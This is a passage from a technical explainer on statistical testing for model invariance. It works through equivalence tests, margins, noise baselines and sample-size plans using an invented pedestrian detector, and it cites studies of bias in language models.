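Equivalent score distributions are not enough to support a claim about the safety of each encounter. That claim needs a violation rate, as it does with balanced flips, because the detector in the swapped example misses each pedestrian in one of the two coats.

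### Two one-sided tests

The standard way to show that two averages are close is to run *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. Knopov and Shvai trace it to the approval of generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs about as much of the copy as of the original. TOST is a demonstration test, so it starts from the assumption that the difference is too large.

The tester first fixes an *equivalence margin* *δ*, the largest average difference that will count as no difference. Suppose *δ* = 0.01. For each pair, the tester subtracts the grey score from the red one. If Δ is the true average of these changes, there are two null hypotheses to reject:

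Δ ≤ −*δ* and Δ ≥ *δ*.

The tester then runs *n* pairs and calculates the observed average change *m*, the standard deviation *s* of the changes, and the *standard error* SE = *s*/√*n*, which measures how much *m* would vary between repeated tests. The two test statistics are

*T*₁ = (*m* + *δ*)/SE and *T*₂ = (*m* − *δ*)/SE.

With a large sample and a 5% error rate, the tester rejects the first hypothesis if *T*₁ is above 1.645 and the second if *T*₂ is below −1.645. The detector passes only if the tester rejects both. With 1,080 pairs, an average change of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.003. *T*₁ is then 3.9 and *T*₂ is −2.6, so the detector passes.

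The tester can reach the same result faster by calculating the 90% confidence interval, *m* ± 1.645 × SE, and checking that all of it lies between −*δ* and *δ*. Here it runs from −0.003 to 0.007, which is inside ±0.01. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% outside on its own side. The chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be both too low and too high. At most one null hypothesis is therefore true, and a false pass requires wrongly rejecting it.

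Some guides are stricter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends checking the 95% interval, which reduces the permitted chance of a false pass to 2.5%. The choice of interval can change the result in a close case. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in language models' decisions, the equivalence bound was 0.084 points, within the margin of 0.090, but the 95% interval for the models' ratings ended at 0.092, outside it.

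A detector can pass TOST even when a difference test finds a significant effect. *NOLLI* (2026) gave language models puzzles in English and Korean, which is close to an invariance test with language as the attribute. McNemar's test found a difference for four of the twelve models, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 percentage points, and all twelve models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

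A one-sided version, called a *non-inferiority* test, checks only that one option isn't worse than another by more than the margin. In simulations of *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for comparing language models with human annotators, a model that was better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time under a non-inferiority rule but only 3.0% under an equivalence rule. An equivalence test should fail this model, because a better model isn't an equivalent one. The clothing test also needs to be two-sided, because neither coat is the baseline and a detector that does better in red does worse in grey.

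A test called an "equivalence test" may still put the burden of proof on the person claiming a difference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the name for a test whose null hypothesis is that the effect lies within the tolerance, which makes it a difference test. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) deliberately puts the burden on the same side, because it is designed to certify violations and avoid declaring them falsely. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to accuse a company of discrimination, but not for a manufacturer who wants to show that a detector is invariant.

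### How many pairs TOST needs

Suppose a detector's score changes have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a true average of zero, and the margin is 0.01. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false pass and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance that this detector passes.

For the interval to fit inside the margin, the observed average must be at least 1.645 standard errors away from either edge. When the true average is zero, the observed average falls within 1.645 standard errors of zero in 90% of tests. The margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors:

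0.01 = 3.29 × 0.10/√*n*, so *n* = (3.29 × 0.10/0.01)² ≈ 1,080 pairs.

In general, for an error rate *α* and power *π*,

*n* ≥ *s*² (*z*₁₋*α* + *z*₍₁₊*π*₎/₂)² / *δ*²,

where *z* with a subscript is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. Knopov and Shvai derive this formula for two independent groups, where the right-hand side is twice as large and *s* is the spread within each group.

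The margin is squared in the formula, so halving it to 0.005 raises the requirement to about 4,330 pairs. Assuming that the true change is exactly zero is also the most favourable case. If the true change is 0.005, a test with 1,080 pairs has only a 50% chance of passing, and 90% power requires about 3,400 pairs. For the training methods that Knopov and Shvai compared, the requirement would rise from twelve runs per method to about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one.

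Using pairs saves a lot of data. Suppose the tester instead photographed different pedestrians in each colour, and the scores within each colour had a standard deviation of 0.25. The test would then need about 13,500 images per colour, because differences in street, pose and light would no longer cancel. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) tests whether a compressed model performs as well as the original. Basing the sample size on how many answers changed, instead of treating the two models' results as independent, altered it by a factor of between 2.3 and 14.7. Pairing helps only if the two results are positively correlated. Knopov and Shvai matched training runs by random seed in two comparisons and found that the results within pairs were negatively correlated. Matching would have raised the number of runs needed from 28 to 36 in one comparison and from 20 to 28 in the other.

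The tester also needs to know the standard deviation before the test, and usually estimates it from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tried this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different random seed. They estimated the standard deviation from five runs per method, calculated the sample size for 80% power, and drew new runs. The actual power was only 60% to 66%, because small pilots often underestimate the standard deviation. When they used an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the pilot's estimate, the power rose to between 78% and 80%, but the test needed about one and a half times as many runs.

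They also warn that if a small share of training runs fails completely, five runs will often include no failures, and the test can then wrongly indicate equivalence much more often than its error rate allows. The detector has the same problem if one coat in several hundred makes the score collapse. A pilot of 50 pairs would probably not include such a coat, and a main test of a few hundred might not either.

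Even when a detector correctly passes the test of averages, its scores can change substantially within individual pairs. If the changes in the worked example follow a normal distribution around zero, about 32% of them are larger than the tolerance of 0.1 from the previous section. The detector could therefore pass with a violation rate more than thirty times the 1% limit. The detector with swapped scores could also pass, but its changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, so it would need about 39,000 pairs for a 90% chance of passing.

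### Comparing whole distributions

To compare more than averages, the tester needs a measure of the distance between two distributions. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between the two coats' cumulative curves, which show the share of scores at or below each value. For the detector, this is the largest difference in detection rate between the coats that any threshold could produce. If the distance is 0.02, the detection rates differ by at most 2 percentage points, whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.7.

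The *Wasserstein distance*, in its simplest form, is the smallest average distance the grey scores would have to move to match the distribution of the red scores. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how much you can learn from a single score about which coat the person was wearing. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

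These measures can give very different results. Suppose every grey coat scores exactly 0.70 and every red coat exactly 0.71. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, which is negligible in most applications. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 1, their maximum, because a threshold between the two scores would separate the coats perfectly.

The Wasserstein distance is also linked to the other comparisons:

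|average change| ≤ Wasserstein distance ≤ average of |change|.

The second inequality holds because matching each grey score to its actual pair is one way of moving the grey scores to the red ones, and the Wasserstein distance uses the way with the smallest average movement. If no score moves by more than 0.1, the distance can't exceed 0.1. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that individual scores move little. In the swapped example, the first two quantities are 0 and the third is 0.6.

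The null hypothesis of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is that the two distributions are identical, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that they match, although many testers treat it as proof. With 50 images per coat, the gap between the curves has to reach roughly 0.27 to be significant at the 5% level. The detector could find 90% of pedestrians in grey and 66% in red without a significant result. With 10,000 images per coat, a gap of 0.02 is enough. The standard test also assumes independent samples, but scores for the same person in two coats usually rise and fall together. This makes chance gaps smaller than they would be with independent samples, so a significant result is even less likely. Using a different distance doesn't fix the main problem. *Multiple testing for outlier detection in functional data* (2017) builds a test on the Wasserstein distance, but the null hypothesis is still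 a distance of zero.

To test for equivalence, the tester fixes a margin for the distance, calculates an upper 95% confidence bound, and passes the detector only if that bound is below the margin. One side is enough, because a distance can't be negative. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a simple bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a measured cumulative curve is likely to be from the true one. With *n* pairs, the true distance is, with at least 95% confidence, no more than

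observed distance + 2√(ln 80/(2*n*)).

For 1,080 pairs, the added term is 0.09. Showing that the distance is below 0.02 would take about 22,000 pairs, even if the two observed curves were identical. The bound is conservative, partly because it ignores the correlation within pairs. Still, it shows that a claim about every possible threshold can require much more data than a claim about the average.

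Other distances usually need other methods. *Hypothesis Test and Confidence Analysis with Wasserstein Distance on General Dimension* (2019) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for the Wasserstein distance, and the tester can compare the upper end with a margin. *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* (2015) sets up a direct test for normal distributions, with the null hypothesis that the distance exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* does the same without assuming a particular shape, using distances that compare many features of two distributions at once. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a tester could *bootstrap* the bound by repeatedly drawing intact pairs of scores from the data with replacement and recalculating the divergence. The result depends on how the tester bins the scores, so the bins have to be fixed in advance.

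### Where the margin comes from

All of these tests depend on the margin, and a wide enough margin makes almost any detector pass. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says that researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data and justify it on practical, clinical or economic grounds. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) takes its margins from the disparities already allowed under regulatory guidance. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. One of the two training methods they compared was more complicated, and they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 wasn't worth the extra work. They acknowledge that they adopted this margin only when they analysed the data.

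Conventions are a poor substitute for such reasons. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calls 0.01 the typical margin for responses between 0 and 1. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.1 on a scale of the same length because this is about half a category in its scoring scheme. For the detector in the worked example, widening the margin from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the required sample from 1,080 pairs to 11.

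Another common approach is to express the margin in standard deviations. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) defends a margin of 0.25 on a five-point scale as stricter than a rule of thumb of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. The interval for the difference between its two audio models ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models narrowly counted as equivalent. Setting a margin in standard deviations has the same defect as DeepTest's tolerance, because noisier scores make the test looser.

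The result also depends on which standard deviation the tester uses. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one detail, such as gender, in the profiles of simulated survey respondents and measured the shifts in their answers in two ways. One divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, and the other divided it by the standard deviation of real people's answers. The first measure can be very large when a model moves every respondent by nearly the same small amount. If a red coat raised every score by between 0.009 and 0.011, the change would be very large by the first measure and trivial by the second.

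A margin can also be too wide for the claim it is meant to support. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence with a margin of 5 percentage points, using three runs, to rule out an effect of 5 points or more. The paper notes that passing this test is compatible with an effect at the threshold. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points, and the archived materials contain no external reason for that number. The test still failed, with an estimated difference of about 10 points.

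Reporting results at several margins shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin chosen. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had people rate answers from ten models and found that eight of the models performed almost equally. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and 24 were with a margin of 3 points, so the conclusion is fairly robust. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares network designs by their prediction error. All ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 but only five with a margin of 0.02, so it matters much more whether the wider margin is justified.

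Extra margins are most informative when they are stricter than the main one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale and added results for 5 and 7. Any comparison that passes at 3 also passes at 5 and 7, so the wider margins could add information only about comparisons that failed at 3.

### Margins read off the data

A tester can calculate the smallest margin at which the data would pass, instead of fixing one. For a large sample, this is |*m*| + 1.645 × SE. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* used this method when it tested whether language models can tell that somebody has altered their internal computation. The models' success rate was 0.07 percentage points above chance, and the smallest passing margin was just under 0.15 points. The paper presents this method as an advantage because the researchers couldn't influence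 the result by choosing a convenient margin.

The drawback is that every data set has a smallest passing margin, so a test at that margin can't fail. Suppose the tester runs only 20 pairs and finds an average change of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Allowing for the small sample, the smallest passing margin is about 0.05. The tester can correctly report that the data exclude an average change of more than 0.05. But calling the detector "equivalent within 0.05" also implies that a change of 0.05 would be harmless, and the 20 pairs provide no evidence of that.

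Zhang and Yang therefore call such results exclusion bounds rather than declarations of equivalence. One of their experiments, with 33 proposals, could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations. They describe it as inconclusive because smaller effects could still be important.

Statisticians disagree about how useful a fixed margin is. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that a test with too small a margin has little power, while one with too large a margin gives a meaningless result. They also say it is unclear how choosing the margin after seeing the data biases the result. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively and should report the bound instead. An ordinary 95% bound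 is valid only if the researcher chose the 95% in advance. Koobs and Koning's method produces a curve of bounds for different confidence levels, which remains valid even if the researcher picks a point on it after seeing the data.

For a research paper, the bound is probably more useful than a verdict, because readers with different needs can compare it with their own limits. A pass criterion for a detector needs a limit that somebody has justified independently of the test results. For example, a tester who obtains a bound of 0.007 can pass the detector if the developer has already shown that an average change of 0.01 is harmless. Without that evidence, the tester can only report the bound.

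## Separating the effect of the attribute from ordinary output noise

When the outputs for a counterfactual pair differ, a tester can attribute the difference to clothing colour only if the network gives repeatable outputs and the edit changed nothing except the colour. These conditions often fail. To estimate how much outputs differ for other reasons, the tester can add a *baseline arm*, a second set of comparisons in which the colour stays the same.

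### Different outputs from identical inputs

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A network's output depends on a huge number of such sums.

The order doesn't usually vary by itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. But a server often processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size can change how the chip splits up the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that varying server load is the main reason hosted language models answer identical requests differently. The lab sent one request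 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different responses, as msuiche reports in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All of them began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation with the models set to always pick the most probable token. When a prompt was repeated exactly, GPT-4o-mini's output differed about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's less than a tenth of the time. These aren't flip rates, because two differently worded answers can contain the same decision.

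Hardware can change decisions too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. With a 32-bit format, the variation disappeared. In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the texts diverged from there. A tester who runs the grey-coat inputs on one machine and the red-coat inputs on another could therefore mistake a hardware effect for an effect of coat colour.

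This noise matters most for uncertain outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the pedestrian detector behaves similarly, rounding is unlikely to flip a decision based on a score of 0.99 but could flip one based on a score of 0.501.

A detector that always runs on the same chip with the same batch size may be exactly repeatable, and the tester can check this by running the same images twice. Some server software for language models offers a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for one such mode. If the product will run without the deterministic mode, though, a test that uses it leaves out noise that users will experience.

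Generative models also add randomness on purpose. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a *temperature* above zero, a model draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. If a model answers "yes" with probability *q*, two independent runs on the same prompt disagree with probability

2*q*(1 − *q*).

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability *q* = 0.9, two independent samples from the same prompt will differ 18% of the time. An invariance test could therefore show a flip rate of 18% for a model that ignores the attribute. Taking the majority of three answers for each prompt would reduce the rate to about 5%, but that result only applies to a product that also takes a majority vote. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can compare those instead and avoid the sampling noise.

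### Edits that change more than the attribute

Software that recolours a coat in an image may also blur its outline or remove its folds. In text, replacing "he" with "she" changes the wording as well as a patient's gender, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it.

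Some side effects of changing the attribute belong in the test. A red coat may reflect less light than a grey one and stand out less against a dark street, as would also happen with real coats. The tester should try to remove a blurred outline, because changing a real coat would not cause one.

### Running a baseline arm

For the pedestrian detector, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Draw source images from the stated distribution and record the detector's score and decision for each.
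2. Run the identical images again. Any flips here come from run-to-run variation.
3. Make a neutral edit of similar size, for example by using the same software to replace each grey coat with another coat in the same grey. Record the flips relative to the original image.
4. Replace the grey coat with a red one and record the flips in the same way.
5. Compare the two edits image by image. Run all versions on the same hardware and in random order, so that changes in server load don't affect one arm more than the other.

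Suppose the tester does this with 10,000 images (these numbers are also invented). Repeating the images causes no flips, the neutral edit flips 3% of decisions, and the red coat flips 4%.

| | Neutral edit flips the decision | Neutral edit doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Red coat flips the decision** | 200 | 200 |
| **Red coat doesn't** | 100 | 9,500 |

McNemar's test can compare the two edits using only the images on which they disagree. The statistic is (200 − 100)²/300 ≈ 33, above the cut-off of 3.84, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the statistic would be only 3.3, too low to be significant.

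The difference of 1 percentage point is the right number for a claim about causes. Changing the coat's colour flips 4% of decisions, but replacing a grey coat with another grey coat flips nearly as many, so most of the 4% is weak evidence that the detector relies on colour in particular or that training on more colours would help.

A test of the claim that at most 1% of pairs flip has to use the full 4% flip rate. The upper 95% confidence bound is about 4.3%, so the detector fails. Subtracting the baseline would make the detector appear to be right at the limit, even though its decision changed for 400 pedestrians. A pedestrian whom the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether the cause is coat colour, a rounding error or general instability. The baseline result is also a problem, because a change that should matter even less than colour flips three times as many decisions as the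 limit allows.

The editing software may cause flips that would never happen on a road, so the flip rate for real coats could be well below 4%. But subtracting 3% doesn't give that rate, because the tester doesn't know how many of the neutral flips came from blurred outlines rather than from a fragility that real coats would also expose. The tester needs better edits, or photographs of the same people in real coats, to find out whether the detector meets the limit.

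### What happened to published effects

Yang and colleagues added baselines to several existing tests of language models. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the attribute edit. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target share. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt.

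A preliminary experiment used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant. The evidence of sensitivity to gender is therefore stronger for the larger model, even though its answers flipped about half as often.

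The main experiment revisited the benchmark paper MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. For each of 100 patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Four edits swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases or added colourful language. The two models, four edits, three questions and five measures of change gave 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Five were significant after a correction for the number of tests, all of them for colourful language on the 8B model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

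Larger neutral edits flipped many more answers. On the question about managing at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the 8B model's answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. Against the baseline with one added sentence, both style edits seemed to have many significant effects, probably because they changed much more text. Large edits were also hard to match. Of the 196 paraphrases meant to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too few. A baseline that changes too little text makes the attribute edit look more influential, so the five surviving effects are a little less secure than they appear.

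Yang and colleagues also used repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt as a baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than sampling alone would produce, but 12 of those were not significant when compared with the paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, rerunning the same input can't show how a model reacts to edits in general.

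The results for DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people with different demographic profiles, are harder to interpret. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, but none of 14 demographic changes had a significant effect relative to a paraphrase. These tests compared how much the output changed but, like a flip rate, ignored the direction, so they don't rule out a net shift in favour of one group.

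A directional test found bias in another data set. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most answers were far from the decision threshold.

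All of these are difference tests, so the non-significant results don't establish invariance. The medical tests also used small samples. Yang and colleagues add that some paraphrases may change the meaning, which would make the baseline too strict.

### Scores detect reliance better than flips do

Yang and colleagues also used simulations to test how well their measures detect a known effect. *Per-sample* metrics, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare the model's probabilities within each pair and average the results. *Per-population* metrics reduce each output to a yes or no and use only the totals. These include the flip rate, as well as mutual information and the phi coefficient, which both measure how closely the answers before and after the edit agree.

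The simulation started from the models' real logits *z* on the unedited prompts and created two artificial arms:

neutral edit: *z* + *e*; attribute edit: *z* + *e*′ + *a*.

Here *e* and *e*′ are independent random noise of the same typical size, and *a* is the extra effect of the attribute, drawn at random for each prompt. Yang and colleagues varied the sizes of the noise and the effect, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination. In one typical condition, the per-sample metrics detected moderate effects almost every time, while the per-population metrics detected them about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone. On a question that the 8B model answered "yes" 99 times out of 100, mutual information and phi never detected an effect. When there was no effect, the average false alarm rate was 4.3%.

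The gap arises partly because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the probability but not the decision. The simulation also drew each yes or no at random from the probabilities, which added sampling noise only to the per-population metrics. The gap would probably be smaller for a detector with a fixed threshold and repeatable scores. The tester can still use scores to find out whether the detector relies on colour, but checking a limit on flips requires counting them.

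### Checking the edits, and what filtering leaves out

A baseline arm measures the average side effects of editing, but it doesn't identify which edits went wrong. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) checks every edit automatically. It looks for superficial patterns that text classifiers exploit, such as treating the word "never" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping its correct label. A short program then checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without being given the expected answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again, up to a set number of times.

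A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Most of the errors were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that even a valid edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. The edits also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

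The audit describes only accepted edits. For sentence pairs, UNMASK's table of sample sizes lists between 55 and 456 accepted edits per pattern, but not how many attempts failed. The table also gives the number of distinct source texts as a percentage of accepted edits. These percentages range from 49% to 100% and are easy to mistake for acceptance rates.

The acceptance rate matters because rejected cases may differ from accepted ones. On a set of sentence pairs that people often disagree about, Qwen3-32B accepted only 73% of the correct labels. A filter like this will probably remove more ambiguous texts than clear ones, and a classifier's decision is most likely to flip on ambiguous texts.

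The same can happen with the pedestrian detector. As in the earlier example, suppose its violation rate is 0.2% in daylight and 5% at dusk, and the tester starts with 1,000 daylight images and 200 dusk images, for an overall rate of 1%. Recolouring works in 95% of the daylight images but only 40% of the dusk images, where the coat's outline is hard to find. That leaves 950 daylight images and 80 dusk images, and the expected violation rate among them is

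(950 × 0.002 + 80 × 0.05)/1,030 ≈ 0.57%.

The detector now looks almost twice as safe, although every accepted edit is valid.

The tester can correct this by recording the acceptance rate for each condition and weighting the results back to the original mix, which gives 1% again. The correction assumes that the accepted dusk images resemble the rejected ones, but they may not, since the editing software is likely to fail on the darkest images, where the detector also performs worst. Counting all 170 rejected images as violations would avoid this assumption but raise the estimate to about 15%. With so many rejections, a tester who wants to show a rate below 1% needs software that can edit dusk images, or real photographs taken at dusk.

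## How many counterfactual pairs a confidence level requires

Once the tester trusts the edits and has fixed the tolerance, each counterfactual pair either counts as a violation or doesn't. The violation limit and the confidence level then determine how many pairs to run. For the invented pedestrian detector, the limit is still 1% and the confidence level is still 95%.

### Tests that allow no violations

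A *zero-failure plan* is a test with a fixed number of pairs that the detector passes only if no violation occurs. As in the earlier example with 20 pairs, *n* independent pairs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the violation rate. This probability falls as *p* rises, so a detector above the limit *L* passes less often than one exactly at the limit. To keep the chance of false acceptance at or below *α*, the tester therefore needs

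(1 − *L*)ⁿ ≤ *α*, or *n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *L*).

With *L* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the plan needs 299 pairs. The same formula gives the other sizes in the table.

| Violation limit | Pairs at 95% confidence | Pairs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about one and a half times as many pairs, while lowering the limit by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

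In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to test whether advice to a rejected loan applicant, such as "improve your credit rating", would still lead to approval after the bank had retrained its model. They drew random small changes to the model's parameters instead of counterfactual pairs. If the advice survived all 1,378 draws, they could claim with 99.9% confidence that it survives at least 99.5% of such changes. In a demonstration on a tiny network, they used 100,000 draws to claim only that the advice survives at least 90% of changes, with confidence within 10⁻⁴⁰ of certainty. At 95% confidence, 100,000 draws without a failure would raise that share to 99.997%, which most people would find more useful.

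A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the violation rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean pairs. It works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For the 20 clean pairs in the earlier example, the rule gives 15%, which is conservative because it is slightly above the exact 13.9%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

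The rule also helps in checking published results. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) sampled sets of prompts that differed only in the demographic group they mentioned, and checked whether a language model's answers showed bias. They used 50 samples per certificate, so the rule gives a bound of about 6% even if no sample shows bias. The best result they could get was slightly weaker, an unbiased share between 93% and 100%, because they calculated two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Two versions of the model Vicuna both averaged this best result on one of the tests. The two models could still differ a lot within those seven percentage points, because 50 samples are too few to narrow the range.

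### Tests that allow some violations

A single violation in 299 pairs fails the detector, but the tester can still calculate a bound. The usual method is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. If *k* of the *n* pairs are violations, the upper 95% bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*.

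C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pairs out of *n*. With *k* = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, the zero-failure formula. With one violation in 299 pairs, the bound is about 1.6%.

A tester can also use the formula to design a test that tolerates a few violations. To allow one, the tester looks for the smallest *n* at which a detector with a rate of 1% would produce at most one violation no more than 5% of the time:

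0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The test requires 473 counterfactual pairs. Every plan in the next table limits the chance of false acceptance to 5%, and the last two columns show how often a good detector would pass.

| Violations allowed | Pairs | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
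| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The zero-failure plan requires the fewest pairs, but it often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still fails about a quarter of the time, because 0.999²⁹⁹ is 0.74. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true rate of about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than the limit. Allowing one violation requires 174 more pairs and reduces the false rejections of the 0.1% detector from 26% to 8%.

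A detector with a rate of 0.5% also meets the requirement, but it has less than a 50% chance of passing under any of these plans. To have a 90% chance, it would need a test of roughly 2,500 pairs that allows about 17 violations. A developer who expects a rate only just below the limit should therefore plan to test thousands of pairs, or improve the detector first.

The tester must fix the number of permitted violations before the test. Suppose the tester plans for 299 clean pairs, sees one violation, and then runs another 174 pairs to try to pass the 473-pair plan. A detector at the 1% limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Plans that let the tester stop early or continue need their own calculation.

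*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a language model produces harmful output, and reports two shortcomings. When the model produced no harmful samples, the lower bound was zero, and when it produced four, the bounds jumped as sampling went on. A pass criterion depends only on the upper bound, so the first shortcoming doesn't affect it. The jumps still matter to anyone who watches the upper bound during the test. In the clothing test, a violation on the last of 299 pairs raises that bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

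### Estimating the rate costs more

All these plans answer a narrow question, whether the violation rate is below the limit. Estimating the rate itself can take far more data. *Hoeffding's inequality* states that for *n* independent pairs, the observed rate *p̂* satisfies

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

To estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the tester sets *ε* = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives *n* = ln 40/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 pairs, about 62 times as many as the zero-failure plan. The gap widens at smaller rates because *n* grows with 1/*ε*². Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points requires over 1.8 million pairs, while showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995 pairs with no failures.

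Hoeffding's inequality requires this many pairs largely because it has to hold for every possible violation rate, including 50%, where chance makes the observed share vary the most. If the rate is low, the Clopper–Pearson method needs far fewer pairs. For example, 8 violations in 800 pairs give a two-sided 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.0%, which is within about one percentage point of the observed 1%. But the tester can't count on a low rate before the test. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for guaranteeing an estimate's accuracy in advance, but it is a poor choice for showing that violations are rare.

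### From a sample size to a tolerance

So far, the tester has fixed a tolerance and counted violations. The statistician Samuel Wilks's method of *tolerance limits* instead uses the sample to calculate a tolerance that covers most future score changes.

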